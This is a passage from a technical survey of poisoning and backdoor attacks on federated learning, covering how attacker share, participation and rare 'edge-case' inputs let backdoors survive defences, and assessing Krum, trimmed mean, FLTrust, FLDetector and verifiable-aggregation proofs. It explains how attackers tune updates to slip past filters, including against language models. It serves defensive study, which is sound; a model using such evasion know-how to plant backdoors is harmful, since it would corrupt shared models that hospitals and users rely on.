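Shome and Eiers also concede that small malicious shifts remain hard to separate from honest variation, but argue that such shifts are less likely to affect the model much. That is reasonable for a single round, but the effect over a whole training run depends on whether training on the honest clients' data reverses the shifts. If it doesn't, a shift of 0.05 per round in the same direction moves the model 5 units in 100 rounds.

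## How the domain and the attacker's strength decide the outcome

Whether small shifts add up to serious damage depends on how many clients send them and how often those clients take part. An attacker's strength also depends on what it knows about the other updates, whether its clients cooperate, and whether it aims to cause general damage or plant a backdoor. Published experiments often change several of these factors at once, so a higher success rate doesn't always mean a better attack method.

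### How many attackers, and how often they take part

Under a norm bound of τ, attackers who submit a fraction δ of all updates can shift the average by at most δτ per round, so δ captures both their number and how often they take part. Compare two federations:

- Ten hospitals take part in every round, and one of them is malicious. δ is 0.1, so the attacker can move the model a distance of 5τ in 50 rounds.
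- One phone in 10,000 is malicious, and the server picks phones at random. δ is 0.0001 on average, so the same distance takes 50,000 rounds.

A typical training run on phones is much shorter than that, so the second attacker runs out of time even if no honest update counteracts the attack.

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic study of backdoors planted by several clients, measured how the number of attackers affects a backdoor's success. They trained image classifiers with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attackers taught the model to give one fixed label to any picture with a small pattern of bars. Without a defence, increasing the number of attackers from one to four raised the share of marked pictures given this label by 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset and model. Increasing it from one to 14 raised the share by 48.7 to 83.4 points.

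A single client can partly make up for having no accomplices by attacking more often. In another test on CIFAR-10, each attacker sent one enlarged update, and 100 rounds of honest training followed. After those rounds, the backdoor's success rate on marked pictures was 22.8 percentage points higher with four attackers than with one. But a lone attacker that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of the group. A malicious hospital that joins every round can attack repeatedly, while a malicious phone has to wait for the server to select it.

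### Knowledge and cooperation

Attackers can do a lot of damage without seeing the honest updates. In the medical experiments by Joshi and colleagues, the attackers used only the data and models of the clients they controlled. They needed at least two clients to estimate how much honest results differ, so a lone malicious hospital would have to rely on other information, such as changes in the shared model, which Mouri and colleagues' malware uses as a guide.

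Attackers can cooperate simply by agreeing on what to send, or they can divide the work. In a distributed backdoor, for example, each attacker trains on one piece of the trigger, and the complete trigger activates the backdoor. Earlier research concluded that dividing the trigger makes backdoors stronger and harder to detect, but it compared several attackers, each using one piece, with a single attacker using the whole trigger. None of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed compared attackers using a divided trigger with the same number of attackers using the complete one.

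When Lian and colleagues made that comparison, with equal tuning on both sides, dividing the mark changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. It helped on several datasets when the pieces were in the four corners of the picture, but usually didn't when the pieces were close together. The number of attackers mattered much more. Dividing the mark didn't help the updates get past the filters the researchers tested.

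### The case that simple defences are enough

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that poisoning research assumes attackers who could hardly exist in production. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs Gboard, and the other two had designed the Min-Max attack. They pointed out that leading attacks assumed control of up to 25% of clients, which would mean 250 million phones for a keyboard with a billion installations.

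Two kinds of attacker are considered realistic for phones. One forges updates, which requires breaking into each phone and keeping control of it. This attacker is assumed to compromise at most 0.01% of clients. The other only poisons data, which is easier, and is assumed to compromise at most 0.1%. These limits are estimates based on surveys and a discussion among experts.

The main argument for such low limits is cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, rent a large network of infected devices, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and keep the malicious code working as the training software changed. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that anyone able to do this could make more money from stolen passwords or ransomware. This argument is good for criminals but weaker for governments. At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones would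 cost $2.5 million.

The table shows the accuracy they reported for plain averaging.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Forged updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

For handwritten characters, the detailed results give different losses: about five points from data poisoning and two from forged updates.

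With a norm bound, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by at most one point at these attacker fractions. Even when 1% of clients were malicious, it fell by less than one point in most settings. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran a slow attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients forging updates. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and the norm bound lost less than five points. The researchers therefore recommended simple rules such as the norm bound, which takes little more computation than averaging. They also found that limiting how much data each client may contribute was an effective defence against data poisoning.

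Random selection explains much of this robustness. In the test on handwritten characters, the server picked 50 of 34,000 simulated clients per round. If 0.01% of the 34,000 forge updates, an attacker appears in only about one round in 200, or two or three times in 500 rounds.

The evidence for plain averaging is weaker than the table suggests. The accuracy figures are the highest from any round, so a model ruined halfway through training would still be reported at its earlier peak. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that under averaging a single forged update can stop all further learning. Real rounds can also be much larger. With 5,000 phones per round and 0.01% of them malicious, about 39% of rounds include at least one attacker. A norm bound is therefore necessary, and it is sufficient for the argument because the limit of δτ per round doesn't depend on how many phones take part.

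Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean also had an advantage in these tests because the server knew how many of the selected clients were malicious in each round. A norm bound doesn't need this information.

The argument depends most on the attacker fraction. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the provider can keep out fake participants. They say that if someone can run millions of fake accounts, the provider should fix its account checks before it deploys federated learning. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) treats fake users as a normal feature of systems that learn from the public. Both papers cite Facebook's removal of more than five billion fake accounts in 2019. How much fake accounts matter for a phone network depends on whether they can join training without a genuine phone.

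In 2026, Mouri and colleagues weakened one part of the cost argument by showing that infected phones don't need to coordinate. But their attacker still has to infect the phones, and their main comparison assumed it controlled 20% of clients, so their work doesn't refute the estimate that real attackers control far fewer.

Two limits of the 2021 experiments matter more. Production data are proprietary, so Shejwalkar and colleagues used pictures and shopping records, although the best-known production system predicts text. They also tested only attacks that do general damage, and they acknowledge in an appendix that flipping labels alone can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences.

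### Ten hospitals instead of a billion phones

In a consortium of ten hospitals, one malicious hospital is 10% of the clients. That is 1,000 times the largest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for forged updates on phones. That hospital also takes part in every round, so random client selection offers no protection.

Shejwalkar and colleagues are also reassuring about such federations, but for different reasons. They consider forged updates unlikely because organisations sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and risk prosecution. They tested data poisoning with 50 organisations, assuming that a small share of the organisations' customers or patients supplied bad data. The poisoning had no effect even under plain averaging, whether the bad data were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations.

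These results don't cover a consortium of ten in which one member is malicious or has been hacked. The argument about contracts is a reason to expect few attacks, but it isn't evidence that an aggregation rule would stop one. In the simulations of phones, attacks became effective against the norm bound when 10% of clients were malicious and used very large poisoned datasets. A phone couldn't process that much data, but a hospital could. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an organisation could inspect its data and remove such large batches, but a malicious one has no reason to do so.

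### Backdoors aimed at rare inputs

An attacker can keep honest training from reversing a backdoor by choosing inputs that hardly any honest client has. Suppose 1,000 of a million phones, or 0.1%, are malicious. If only 200 honest users write about a certain village, the attackers outnumber them five to one on that subject.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, call this an edge-case backdoor. Its targets are ordinary inputs that a model would normally handle correctly but that rarely occur in the training data. They planted such backdoors in five tasks:

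| Task | Clients in total / per round | Inputs the attacker chose | Planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 200 / 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | Label them "truck" |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 / 30 | Sevens from old Swedish church records | Read them as ones |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 / 10 | People in certain traditional dress | Give an unrelated label |
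| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 / 10 | Praise for the director Yorgos Lanthimos | Call it negative |
| Next-word prediction | 80,000 / 100 | Sentences about Athens | Complete them negatively |

To test whether rarity mattered, researchers gave some of the rare inputs to honest clients with the correct labels. The attacker held all of these inputs, then half, then a tenth. In every task the backdoor weakened as honest clients held more of them, probably because their training erased it. The backdoor was still fairly strong when honest clients held half.

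The attack was partly a response to Sun and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that a norm bound largely stopped backdoors that relied on enlarged updates. Wang and colleagues had the attacker train on a mixture of rare and ordinary examples and repeatedly pull its model back to within an allowed distance of the shared one. With careful tuning, this version got past every defence they tried, including norm bounds, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median. Krum made the attack stronger, because whenever it selected the attacker's update, it ignored all the honest ones.

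A weaker attacker, who could only poison data and had to train as instructed, got past the norm bound and the geometric median on CIFAR-10. Krum and Multi-Krum stopped the attack there because training on the poisoned data produced unusually large updates. On tweets, the attack also got past Multi-Krum.

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why small updates can be enough. Many models make mistakes when someone alters an input very slightly. Suppose that altering each of $r$ target inputs by at most $\varepsilon$ would produce the attacker's label. Then, under certain conditions, the attacker can change one layer's weights from $W$ to $W'$ so that the model gives this label to the unaltered inputs and still treats a given set of ordinary examples exactly as before. The change can be as small as

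$$\|W - W'\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{r}}{\lambda} ,$$

where $\lambda$ measures how distinct all these examples look to that layer. It is close to zero if the layer responds almost identically to two of them, so the bound is tighter for targets that don't resemble ordinary examples. The proof requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are examples, which is a strong condition for a large dataset. It makes small backdoors plausible in large networks but does not prove that every real network has one.

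An attacker doesn't have to take part often to plant a backdoor. Wang and colleagues varied the attacker's participation from every round to one round in 100. Rarer attacks worked more slowly, but the backdoor still took hold if training lasted long enough. With ten clients per round, one attack in 100 rounds is 0.1% of all updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider that the highest realistic share for data poisoning on phones, so an attacker too weak to do general damage might still manage a backdoor.

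Filtering can also remove the honest clients who could correct the model. In one test, Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest pictures among the attacker and ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly. Krum never selected any of these honest clients, and Multi-Krum accepted them only when several appeared in the same round. These filters can therefore accept an attacker who adjusts its update to look ordinary while rejecting honest clients with the same kind of pictures.

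By November 2026, filters had produced better results than norm bounds against attackers who don't disguise their updates. The table shows how often the backdoor worked when Lian and colleagues placed four attackers among 100 clients. FLAME is the filter that clusters updates, shortens them and adds noise, and that failed against Mouri and colleagues' attack.

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
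|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 0.2% | 1.4% | 9.4% |
| FLAME | 0.1% | 1.7% | 27.7% |
| Norm bound with added noise | 0.4% | 66.2% | 71.5% |

FLAME let through about a fifth of the malicious updates on each dataset. The backdoor almost never worked on the two simpler datasets, but it worked on more than a quarter of marked pictures on CIFAR-10. A filter's detection rate therefore doesn't determine how much damage the remaining updates do. The attackers also trained for longer on CIFAR-10, which may explain part of the difference.

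These results favour Multi-Krum, but Lian and colleagues, unlike Wang and colleagues, did not test attackers who optimise their updates to avoid detection. Both studies show that Multi-Krum can stop a plain backdoor on CIFAR-10 that a norm bound lets through. Neither study contradicts the 2019 result for attackers who rely on very large updates, but that result doesn't extend to backdoors in general.

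### Medical images, photographs and language

Even without an attack, the same rule lowers accuracy more in some domains than in others. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured an accuracy of 86.6% for averaging, 86.2% for Multi-Krum and 84.2% for the coordinate-wise median. In the federation of six skin-lesion centres described earlier, the median lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, compared with 2.4 on CIFAR-10, and Multi-Krum lowered it by 1.6, compared with 0.4. Krum did badly in both experiments, reaching only 46.9% on CIFAR-10. The two experiments use different models and measure accuracy differently, but the theory predicts a larger loss when a few quite different hospitals replace many clients.

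Medical images are not always the harder case under attack. Joshi and colleagues tested breast-tissue images and CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, ten clients and three attackers. The table shows the AUC, which for a two-way decision is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Attack | Breast tissue, trimmed mean | Breast tissue, Krum | CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | CIFAR-10, Krum |
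|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Small shift | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Min-Max | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Learned attack (Joshi and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

The two older attacks did much more damage on CIFAR-10. The trimmed mean protected the breast-tissue model well but failed on chest X-rays, where four attackers using the learned attack reduced the model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.52. With Krum, the AUC on the same images fell from 0.70 to 0.43. A rule that works for one kind of medical image may therefore fail for another, so a federation can't rely on a result from a different task.

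The number of weights also affects how much room an attacker has. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider clients whose gradients differ only through random sampling. If each of $d$ weights has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ per example and a client averages over $s$ examples, its gradient typically lies about

$$\sigma\sqrt{d/s}$$

from the true mean. With a million weights, 100 examples and σ = 0.01, this distance is 1, although each individual weight is typically off by only 0.001. An attacker could put the whole distance into one weight and change it by 1,000 times its normal variation without being unusually far from the group. With ten billion weights, it could change one weight by 100,000 times the normal variation.

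The trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median prevent this trick because they check each weight separately, but they still allow a small shift in every weight, and these shifts add up to a similar distance. The calculation assumes independent noise of equal size in every weight. If honest updates vary mainly in a few directions, the distance grows more slowly with model size.

Language models have many weights, and honest users disagree strongly, for instance about how to complete "vaccines are", an example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues. Gradients from language data also vary greatly in length because most sentences are rare, so a long update is weaker evidence of an attack. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that securing large models will greatly reduce their accuracy. They base this conclusion on statistical limits, not on measurements of a particular federated system.

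Fine-tuning a language model means training an existing one further for a particular use. A federation can do this by freezing most of the weights and training only a small added set, which reduces the problem of size by making $d$ much smaller. But users still disagree on how to finish a sentence, and the backdoor about Athens still exploits how few honest clients have examples of a rare subject.

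How much protection is enough depends on how much harm an error does. People can ignore a poor keyboard suggestion, so losing one percentage point of average accuracy may be acceptable. In a medical model, losing half a point could mean 50 undiagnosed tumours among 10,000 patients. A keyboard model can also do harm that barely affects its average accuracy, for instance by suggesting insults whenever someone mentions a particular group.

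### Assuming too few or too many attackers

Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean need an estimate $q$ of the number of attackers. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) shows what happens when the estimate is wrong.

If $q$ is too low, the error may have no limit. Suppose four attackers all send a huge positive value and the server cuts only the three largest values for each weight. One attacker's value remains in the average, and it can be as large as the attacker likes. Chen and colleagues prove that training can then diverge, even on tasks where it would otherwise reach the best model.

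If $q$ is too high, the rule remains safe but discards more honest information than necessary. When the true number of attackers is $q^*$, the robustness constant κ from the formal guarantee can't be smaller than

$$\frac{q}{n - q^* - q} .$$

This lower limit rises with $q$ even if nobody attacks. Chen and colleagues also show that a suitable rule comes within a constant factor of this limit.

Overestimating the number of attackers raises the limit on κ much less in a large round than in a small consortium. If 0.1% of phones are malicious and 1,000 take part in each round, a round has one attacker on average. If the server assumes ten, the actual number will exceed that in only about one round in 100 million, and the limit on κ is still only about 0.01. In a consortium of ten hospitals with one attacker, the limit is 0.13 if the server assumes one attacker, 0.29 if it assumes two and 0.5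 if it assumes three.

Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, either with no attackers or with four that sent random noise. The table shows the model's accuracy; guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

| Assumed attackers, $q$ | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data |
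|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 65.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 79.6% | 53.0% | 9.9% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 51.9% | 25.7% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 48.5% | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 43.4% | 74.0% | 43.7% |

Assuming three attackers when there were four ruined the model. Assuming seven when there were none made it only 2.4 points worse if clients had similar data, but 22.2 points worse if their data were very different. With very different data and $q = 4$, the model did better with four attackers than with none, presumably because the rule then removed noise instead of some honest values.

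A server that is unsure of $q$ should therefore choose a high value when clients are similar and numerous. But in a small consortium with varied patients, a low estimate risks losing the whole model, while a high one discards what the most unusual members contribute.

### When outlier-based rules do well or badly

The conditions below interact. A backdoor on rare inputs, for example, can succeed even when attackers are few.

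| Condition | Rules tend to do well | Rules tend to do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' share of updates | Far below 1%, as is plausible for a large phone network | 10% or more, as with one malicious hospital in ten |
| Participation | Attackers appear rarely and honest training undoes their changes | Attackers join every round, or nothing undoes their changes |
| Form of the attack | Very long updates or random noise | Updates adjusted to stay within the honest spread |
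| Goal | General damage | A backdoor on inputs that few honest clients have |
| Honest data | Similar across clients | Very different, with rare cases at one or two clients |
| Model and task | Few weights, and people agree on the right answer | Many weights, and people disagree |
| Assumed number of attackers | A little too high in a large round | Too low in any round, or much too high with few, varied clients |
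| Cost of an error | A small loss of average accuracy is acceptable | A few wrong answers can cause serious harm |

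## Judging updates against a trusted reference

All but a few of the defences so far use the clients' own updates to determine what counts as normal, and some of those clients may be attackers. The natural fix is to give the server its own information, such as a few clean examples it has collected or a record of what each client sent before. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) mentions that Google has employees type on Gboard to produce clean examples for its word-prediction model.

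### A reference direction

FLTrust requires a small clean set of examples, called the root dataset, which usually holds 100. In each round the server trains on this set exactly as a client would and obtains its own update $x_0$. It then gives every client's update a trust score

$$t_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{x_i \cdot x_0}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_0\|}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point apart. The server stretches or shrinks every update to the length of $x_0$ and averages the results, using the trust scores as weights:

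$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{\sum_i t_i}\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\|x_0\|}{\|x_i\|}\,x_i .$$

Suppose a model has two weights and the server's own update is (1, 0). Two honest clients send (4, 3) and (3, −4), and three attackers send (−100, 0). The honest clients get trust scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and the attackers get 0. The aggregated update is (0.71, 0), although three of the five clients are malicious. The coordinate-wise median would have returned −100 for the first weight.

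Unlike rules that only compare clients with each other, FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, because the server judges clients' updates against its own. In tests on MNIST with 100 clients, Cao and colleagues found that the model's error stayed close to normal with up to 90% of clients malicious. They also report that, across six datasets, FLTrust withstood attacks optimised against it when roughly 40–60% of clients were malicious.

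They also prove that, for any number of attackers, the final model's distance from the best one is at most of order $\sigma\sqrt{d/s}$, where $d$ is the number of weights, $s$ the number of root examples and $\sigma$ the noise per example. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and root examples from the same distribution as the clients' data. But training on the root examples alone would give an error of the same order, so the theorem limits the harm attackers can do without showing that honest clients contribute anything.

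The experiments show that the clients' updates reduce the model's error. On MNIST, training on the 100 root examples alone gave an error of 21%. With the clients' updates, the error was 5%, and at most 6% when 20 of the 100 clients attacked.

In those tests, the root examples were a random sample of the clients' data, which a real server couldn't draw. So Cao and colleagues also tried root datasets in which one digit was too common. The table shows the model's error on MNIST.

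| Share of root examples showing one digit | No attack | Attack optimised against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (representative) | 5% | 6% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% |

The method tolerates a moderately skewed reference, but a badly skewed one ruins the model even when every client is honest. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) generates synthetic examples from the shared model's history instead of collecting data. An attacker who has already influenced that history might also influence the reference.

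### Testing the model with and without an update

Instead of comparing directions, the server can test what an update does. Fang and colleagues proposed error-rate rejection, which requires a small labelled test set and an assumed number of attackers, $q$. For each client $i$, the server builds one model with that client's update and one without it, and computes

$$E_{\text{with}} - E_{\text{without}} ,$$

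the difference between their error rates on the test set. It drops the $q$ updates with the largest differences and aggregates the rest. A variant uses the loss instead of the error rate.

Fang and colleagues tested both versions on a simple MNIST classifier with 100 clients, 20 of them attackers, and 100 test examples. The table shows the model's error.

| Rule | No attack | Attack designed for Krum | Attack designed for the trimmed mean |
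|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 72% | 13% |
| Krum with error-rate rejection | 14% | 62% | 13% |
| Krum with loss-based rejection | 14% | 58% | 14% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 15% | 23% |
| Trimmed mean with error-rate rejection | 12% | 17% | 21% |
| Trimmed mean with loss-based rejection | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| Median | 13% | 17% | 19% |
| Median with error-rate rejection | 13% | 21% | 25% |
| Median with loss-based rejection | 13% | 20% | 13% |

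Loss-based rejection completely undid the attack designed for the trimmed mean, but error-rate rejection made the median worse under both attacks. Fang and colleagues explain that the test can remove honest updates. With 100 test examples, the error rate moves in steps of one percentage point, and a single client among 100 will often change no answers, so many updates tie. The loss reflects smaller changes, which probably explains why it worked better.

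Neither version protected Krum, probably because Krum uses only one update. If the server leaves out the selected attacker's update, Krum can select a nearly identical one from another attacker, so the models with and without the first update perform about equally badly.

In *Trial and Trust*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) test each update separately instead. The server applies the update to the current model and weights it according to how much the loss falls on a small trial set. An update that raises the loss gets no weight in that round. They tried this with five hospitals training a model to detect an irregular heartbeat, using 100 recordings from an outside public collection as the trial set. Four of the five hospitals sent the honest gradient reversed and halved. A score that combines the detection rates for sick and healthy patients, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.953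 without the attack to 0.946 with it, while the F1 score fell further, from 0.83 to 0.68.

FLTrust scored only 0.06 on the combined measure in the same test. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute the low score to FLTrust relying on an honest majority, but its formula doesn't require one. A mismatch between the outside recordings and the hospitals' own data is another possible cause.

### Comparing a client with its own past

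A server without any examples can still check whether a client's updates fit together over time. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, start from the fact that an honest client's gradient changes in a predictable way when the shared model changes. The server predicts each client's next update as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{\,t} = x_i^{\,t-1} + \hat{H}\,(w_t - w_{t-1}) ,$$

where $\hat{H}$ estimates how fast gradients change as the weights change. The server computes $\hat{H}$ from the recent history of the shared model and the combined updates. It measures the distance between each client's predicted and actual update, scales these distances so that rounds are comparable, and averages them over several rounds. If the averages fall into separate clusters, the server divides the clients into two groups, removes the group with the higher scores and restarts training.

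For example, suppose an honest client's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-3)^2$, so its gradient is $w - 3$. At $w = 1$ it sends −2. If the model then moves to 1.5 and $\hat{H}$ is 1, the server predicts −1.5, which is exactly what the client sends.

This method has an advantage over comparing clients with each other, because a client with unusual data can still send consistent updates. But the server uses the same $\hat{H}$ for every client. A second honest client with the loss $2(w-3)^2$ sends −8 and then −6. The server predicts −7.5 for the second update, so the client looks inconsistent because its loss is steeper.

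Attackers can also be consistent. Those in the earlier impossibility example sent $w - 10$ in every round, as honest clients with different data would, so with $\hat{H} = 1$ the server would predict their updates perfectly. Zhang and colleagues report accurate detection, including against attacks adapted to their method. However, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients accurately, and attributed this to differences between the clients' data.

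In *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, Han, Buyukates and colleagues (2023) use past models to decide when to filter. The server compares each client's model with the last one it accepted from that client and with the last shared model. It filters only if some similarity is too low, so it skips filtering in most rounds without an attack. When it does filter, it removes models whose distance from the last shared model is well above average, for instance by more than three standard deviations. That cut-off would never remove a model in a federation of ten hospitals, because among ten values none can lie more than about 2.85 sample standard deviations above the mean. Han and colleagues also assume that at least half the clients are honest and that attackers don't adapt to the defence. The server gives the clients a cryptographic proof that it ran the filter correctly, but the clients give no such proof about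 their training.

### Two games

Raynal and Troncoso object that a party able to judge updates reliably would have little need for those updates. They formalize the objection with two games.

- **Recognition game.** The player receives one update, which comes either from an honest client or from an attacker, and must decide which. It can use its own data and any other information it has, such as the rest of the round's updates.
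- **Learning game.** The player receives only its own data. It must produce a model whose loss on the whole task is within a margin ε of the best possible.

The player can be a server or a client. Its learning potential is the difference between its chances in the learning game when it uses only its own data and when it uses everybody's data combined. A player with a high learning potential gains a lot from collaboration.

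The theorem for distance-based rules states that a player who always wins the recognition game with such a rule also wins the learning game for every ε. Such a player has a learning potential of zero. The theorem's proof is the search argument described earlier.

Error-rate rejection belongs to another class, behaviour-based rules, which compare how models perform on examples. By the corresponding theorem, a player's advantage in the recognition game is proportional to its advantage in the learning game. Both advantages depend on how well the player's data represent the whole task. If the loss on those data is within ε of the true loss for every possible model, the player can judge updates well, but it can also train a model whose true loss is within 2ε of the best model's by minimising the loss on its own data. If other clients have kinds of data that the player lacks, it has more to learn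 from them, but it can't tell how their updates affect performance on those kinds of data.

Raynal and Troncoso tested this on MNIST with ten participants and no attackers. Nine held between 5% and 15% of the training images each, and the tenth judged updates using varying amounts of data. They counted an update as harmful if it worsened performance on the full dataset. When the tenth participant had a random 10% of the images, it accepted 37% of harmful updates under error-rate rejection and 32% under a similar rule based on another loss. When it had images of only two of the ten digits, half of the updates it accepted were harmful. Its judgments improved as its data grew and its learning potential shrank. The same was true when a server judged the updates.

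These error rates don't directly measure how often an attack would succeed, because the "harmful" updates came from honest participants. Many may have been only slightly harmful, which makes them the hardest to classify but also the least important to get right. A crude attack would be easier to recognise, but Raynal and Troncoso point out that an attacker who adapts to the test could be harder to catch.

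### Whether judging is easier than learning

The theorem for distance-based rules doesn't cover imperfect filters. Its proof is also just a sketch, and it wrongly equates recognising harmless updates with recognising helpful ones. An update of zero is harmless, but a player can recognise it without knowing anything about the task. On imperfect filters, Raynal and Troncoso respond that an attacker can exploit the remaining errors round after round, as happened in their experiments on distance-based rules. In the abstract of their 2025 conference paper, they conclude that such rules can't eliminate the risk of compromise without preventing learning, and are therefore unsuitable for medicine and self-driving cars. Eliminating the risk is a very demanding standard, and a defence that doesn't meet it can still prevent most of the damage.

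The proof for behaviour-based rules is also a sketch. It shows that representative data help with both games, but not that success in one is strictly proportional to success in the other. It also requires the player's data to give an accurate loss for every possible model, whereas a server judging updates has to test only a few particular models. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, shows how much this helps. To estimate the error rates of $m$ fixed models to within ε, with 95% confidence in all the estimates together, a server needs at most

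$$s = \frac{\ln(40m)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

random test examples. For a margin of five percentage points, that is about 740 examples for one model and 1,660 for 100 models. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, although it usually matters a great deal for learning. Judging can therefore take far fewer examples than learning. FLTrust's results on MNIST agree, since 100 examples were enough to filter out the attacks but not to train a good model.

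The advantage is smaller against subtle attacks. One client among 100 may change the error rate by much less than five points in a round. Measuring the error rate to within half a point instead of five takes up to 100 times as many examples, or about 166,000 for 100 models. The formula also assumes that the models don't depend on the test examples. A server that reuses the same examples for thousands of rounds gradually violates this assumption, because its earlier decisions, which relied on those examples, shape the later models.

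Another way to exploit the difference is to let the clients judge the models. In *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2025), the server keeps a list of models. In each round, one randomly chosen client trains one of them further, and the server adds the result to the list. Every client then votes for the model that does best on its own data, and the server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

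If 20% of clients are honest, the list must hold at least five models, so there are six candidates in each vote. If all the honest clients vote for the same good model, it gets at least 20% of the votes. The attackers have only 80% to divide among the other five, so at least one of those gets 16% or less and the good model survives. The server needs no data and no honest majority, but the guarantee is only that the list will contain a good model, and each client still has to pick a model from it. The convergence proof of Liu and colleagues also assumes that clients have similar data. Honest clients with different data may split their votes, and then a good model can lose.

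### Inputs that the reference lacks

Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't help if the reference lacks a whole class of inputs. In the example with two weights, suppose the second weight affects the model's output only on children's scans, and the server's root dataset contains only adults' scans. This is why the second entry in the server's own update, (1, 0), is zero.

An honest children's hospital might send (0, 5), which is at right angles to the server's update, so FLTrust gives it a trust score of 0 and ignores it. An attacker that sends (1, 1) gets a score of 0.71, between those of the two honest clients. If the three attackers send (1, 1) instead of (−100, 0), the result changes from (0.71, 0) to (0.71, 0.43). The attackers have moved the weight for children's scans without changing how the model behaves on adults' scans.

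Error-rate rejection has the same limitation. If the test set contains only adults' scans, a change to the second weight alters none of the answers, so the measured difference is zero whether the change helps or harms children. The backdoors on rare inputs described earlier exploit this kind of gap. The server's operator could add children's scans to the reference, but would first have to know that they were missing and then obtain data that hospitals join a federation to avoid sharing.

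Even a fully representative reference wouldn't show how a client produced its update. A free-rider can submit a copy of the last change to the shared model. While the model is improving steadily, that copy will often point in roughly the same direction as the server's own update and lower the loss on the server's test set. FLTrust would then give the copy a positive trust score, and a loss-based test would accept it. The server would be right that the update was useful, even though the free-rider had done no training.

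## Checking the submitted value and checking the computation

To find out whether a client trained, the server needs evidence about the computation. Cryptography can supply such evidence without revealing the client's data, but papers on "verifiable" federated learning use it to prove three different claims:

| Claim | Who proves it | What a valid proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden update obeys a bound | Client | Whether the client trained at all |
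| The server ran its filter as announced | Server | Whether the accepted updates came from training |
| The prescribed training produced the update | Client | Whether the training data were honest |

Only a proof of the last claim establishes execution integrity.

Most of these proofs start from a commitment. *RoFL* (2021) defines it as a function $c = \mathrm{Com}(v, r)$ of a value $v$ and a random number $r$. The client publishes $c$ and keeps $v$ and $r$ secret. Nobody can work out $v$ from $c$, and the client can't feasibly find a different value that gives the same $c$. The client then uses a zero-knowledge proof to convince a verifier that $v$ has some property, such as lying between −1 and 1, without revealing $v$.

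### Proofs that a hidden update obeys a bound

Under secure aggregation, the server can't measure the length of an individual update, so it can't apply a norm bound directly. In RoFL, each client commits to its update and proves that the hidden numbers satisfy a constraint the server set in advance. If the bound is 2, a client that commits to −59 can't produce a valid proof. EIFFeL and ACORN also check hidden updates.

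Such proofs can take a lot of computation. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) reports that ACORN took 261 seconds on each client and about 85 minutes on the server in one setting, and ran out of memory in another. The paper's own system, RiseFL, reduces the computation by testing the update along random directions. If the entries of a direction are independent standard normal numbers, the squared projection of an update onto it equals the update's squared length on average. A thousand directions therefore give a good estimate of the length, however many weights the model has. The estimate is still random, so the server must allow a margin to avoid rejecting honest clients. With the settings Su and colleagues used to test this rule, an update about 30% longer than the bound would pass half the time.

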